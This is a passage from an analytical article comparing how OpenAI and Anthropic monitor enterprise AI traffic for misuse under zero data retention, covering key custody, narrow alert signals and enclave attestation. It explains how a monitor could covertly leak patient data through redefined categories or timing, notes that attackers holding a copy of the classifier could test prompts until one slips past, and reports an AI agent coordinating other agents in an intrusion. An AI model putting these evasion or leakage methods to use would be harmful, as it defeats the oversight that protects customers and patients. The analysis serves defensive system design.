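| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI, on machines its announcement doesn't describe | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
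| Where the records are | The customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to use its own storage | The customer's own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the monitor sends out | The type and severity of the activity to OpenAI, and a full alert to the customer | A "Safety Case" to the customer, without prompts or answers |
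| Who investigates | The customer, which may choose to show OpenAI the evidence | The customer |
| Main exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Records that the law requires Anthropic to keep, and possibly flagged conversations |
| State in early December 2026 | Known only to be in tests with early customers | Public beta |

EFS is further along. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the release as a public beta. EFS works through Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud, and Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

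Customers who weren't yet on EFS could get a temporary exemption. Since September, eligible companies have been able to use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. AWS set the exemption on Bedrock to end on 31 December 2026. The exemption somewhat weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was essential, because Anthropic ran the same models without retention for some of its largest customers for several months. But Anthropic chose which customers were eligible, and it could reasonably expect established companies to attack others less often than anonymous users. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that it still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

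According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers using EFS also can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. A hospital that wanted to write all its discharge letters overnight would have to send the requests one by one. Anthropic also steers organisations with patient records towards a separate HIPAA arrangement, which requires safeguards for stored data rather than immediate deletion.

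OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it doesn't appear to have published the paper or announced a wider rollout by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that, until the paper came out, nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's claim that it finds patterns across requests without its staff reading them.

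OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention attestation, so it gives the hospital no way to verify which program reads its stored notes or what that program sends to OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't mention attestation either. OpenAI promises attestation for Private Inference, a separate feature it began testing in November, and may eventually run its safety monitoring the same way.

### Who can still read the notes?

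Both companies promise that their staff won't read the customer's text. This is a weaker promise than the one an enclave is meant to support, because each company's software still reads every note twice, once to answer it and once to compare it with earlier requests. Neither announcement shows that the company would be unable to copy the notes either time, which matters if the hospital's threat model includes the AI company.

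Customer-held keys make the second reading easier to observe. Anthropic says every operation it performs with a customer's key appears in the customer's cloud audit logs. The hospital could see when the monitor opened its records, but not what it searched for. The hospital could also withdraw the key, but then the monitor would stop working and the AI company would have good reason to stop serving the hospital.

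In some cases, people may also read the content. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. AWS has a similar exception on Bedrock for images in prompts or answers. This matters to a hospital because a doctor might upload a photograph of a child's injury, and a classifier could wrongly flag it as abuse material. Someone at the AI or cloud company might then look at the patient's photograph.

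To handle this exception, the program inside the enclave would have to be designed to release whole images, because a category and a severity score would not be enough. Attestation would at least let the hospital's advisers confirm that the approved build included this function and that it released only images the classifier had flagged.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's exception for flagged text applies to EFS. Its documentation lists EFS as one of three data arrangements. Under a section on retention "regardless of arrangement", Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged conversation for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. But Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage, and that their staff can't review it. If the exception applies to EFS, Anthropic could keep the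 conversations that a customer would most want to investigate privately. The hospital should make sure its contract specifies whether the exception applies.

### What can a narrow signal reveal?

OpenAI calls its signal "narrowly defined". If it has eight categories of misuse and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible signals, so each one carries five bits.

A 500-token patient note, at four bytes per token, contains 16,000 bits. A dishonest monitor that leaked five bits per alert would need 3,200 alerts to send out the whole note. The hospital would probably notice that many alerts about its discharge letters if it received a copy of each.

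But five bits are enough to answer a question. If the AI company redefined one category as "mentions HIV", a single signal would reveal a diagnosis. If only one patient went home from a ward that afternoon, matching the signal with the billing records for the ward's account could also identify that patient. Limiting the signal's size therefore restricts how much information can leave, but what that information reveals still depends on how the categories are defined.

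An honest signal can also reveal sensitive information. An alert for "biological, high severity" from a hospital's infectious-disease laboratory might suggest that doctors there are treating an unusual infection, well before the hospital is ready to announce it. The hospital therefore needs the classifier to be accurate as well as honest.

The AI company keeps some results under any of these arrangements. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even for customers with ordinary zero data retention, to enforce its usage policy. A year of these results could show which accounts often discuss drugs, violence or security flaws, even though a single result reveals little.

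### What stops the owner of the classifier from widening it?

In the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, the main restraints on the company are its contract and its reputation. A customer that receives full alerts can check whether they fit the agreed categories, but it can't detect a second signal that goes only to the company. A court could also order the company to add a category without telling customers.

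Running the classifier in an enclave would give the hospital more control. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on private computing, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety guardrails without routine human access. Neither company has described such a monitor in detail, but the parts already exist, and one could work like this:

1. The hospital encrypts its note for the enclave, which runs the model and a classifier together. If the classifier finds a dangerous request, the enclave refuses it on the spot and tells nobody outside.
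2. The enclave encrypts the note and the answer with a key that only an approved monitor can obtain, and puts them in the hospital's own storage.
3. At intervals, the monitor fetches the last 30 days of records, decrypts them inside the enclave and looks for patterns.
4. If it finds one, it sends the AI company one of the 32 signals. It sends the hospital the same signal and a list of the requests behind it.

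The monitor's measurement would cover the classifier and its list of categories, so the AI company couldn't add a "mentions HIV" category without producing a build that the hospital hadn't approved.

The approved program could also limit how often it sends signals. If it sent exactly one a day, with "nothing to report" among the 32 values, the AI company would receive 1,825 bits a year, or about 228 bytes (57 tokens). Sending the signal at a fixed time of day would prevent the monitor from leaking anything through its timing. However, the company might learn of an attack up to a day late, so the enclave would have to block urgent cases by itself, for example by locking an account after 20 refused requests.

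Step 2 needs one more protection. Encryption stops an attacker inside the hospital from reading the records in the hospital's storage or altering them unnoticed, but the attacker could still delete them to destroy evidence. The enclave could number the records and chain their hashes together, as public software logs do, so that missing records would be noticed. It would also have to store the latest hash somewhere safe, or the attacker could replace the whole set of records with an older copy.

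The harder problem is that the hospital has to approve a classifier that the AI company wants to keep secret, because attackers with a copy could privately test prompts on it until one got through. The company could run the classifier in a sandbox whose code the hospital can read. The sandbox would guarantee the size and timing of the classifier's signals, but it couldn't guarantee that the "biological" signal is sent only for biological misuse. An independent auditor could test this by running the classifier on thousands of harmless medical notes, including many about HIV, and checking that it sends no signal, but could still miss a rule that reacts only to one patient's name.

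Frequent updates make this worse, because the AI company wants to change the classifier within hours of a new attack, and every change produces a new measurement for the hospital and the auditor to approve. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incidents. As a compromise, the company could update the classifier at any time while the categories, the signal format and the rate limit stay fixed in the sandbox. The hospital would have to trust the company not to change what each category covers, but the company could receive at most 57 tokens' worth of information a year.

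### Should the provider or the customer hold the evidence?

Anthropic argues for holding the text because of what investigators can do with it. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's September report on an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Investigators probably could not have worked that out from a category and a severity score.

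A provider that holds all the records can also compare them across customers. If a thief split an attack evenly across stolen logins from five hospitals, each hospital's records might look normal on their own. EFS analyses a rolling window of traffic, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the analysis can link records held by different customers.

A monitor that looks for rare crimes also raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations belong to attacks, and the monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 would be correct. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to find the nine. If the AI company can't, it must choose between suspending many innocent customers and leaving the attackers alone.

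OpenAI lets customers share evidence to appeal a decision or explain a legitimate activity. But confidentiality rules might prevent an innocent hospital from showing patient notes to outsiders. A guilty customer would also refuse to share evidence, so the AI company learns little from a refusal.

The main argument against central records is that they could be stolen or demanded by a court. If the hospital sends 200 notes a day, a 30-day store holds 6,000 of them, and a thief who gets in for an hour could take them all. Without the store, the same thief would get only the notes that arrived during that hour. Canary tests by Dragos showed that attackers do break into AI providers. A thief could also break into customers' own storage, but would have to do so separately for each customer. Without central records, a court order to the AI company would also yield much less.

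Customers in regulated industries also objected to having outsiders review their flagged prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-security group worked with Anthropic on who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. According to Anthropic, many customers accepted that a person should check each flag but wanted that person to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared to see confidential material. A hospital's own reviewer would also recognise faster than an outsider that a question about anthrax was routine.

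Gogia describes the disagreement as one about evidence: Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia also warns that customers must then do the investigating themselves. A large bank has a security team for this, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows what to do with a Safety Case when it receives one.

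Customer-held evidence works best when the customer is the victim. If somebody has stolen the hospital's login, or an agent has started breaking into other systems, the hospital wants to investigate and has the records to do so. The evidence works badly when the attacker is the customer or the administrator who receives the alerts, because the attacker can give a false explanation for an alert and the AI company has only a category and a severity score to check it against.

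For those cases, the AI company could require an outside reviewer whom both sides accept, such as a security firm cleared to read patient records. The enclave would release the flagged conversations to that reviewer alone, and log what it released and why in a record the hospital could read. The reviewer would give the AI company a verdict but not the text. The hospital would still have to let one more organisation read some of its notes.
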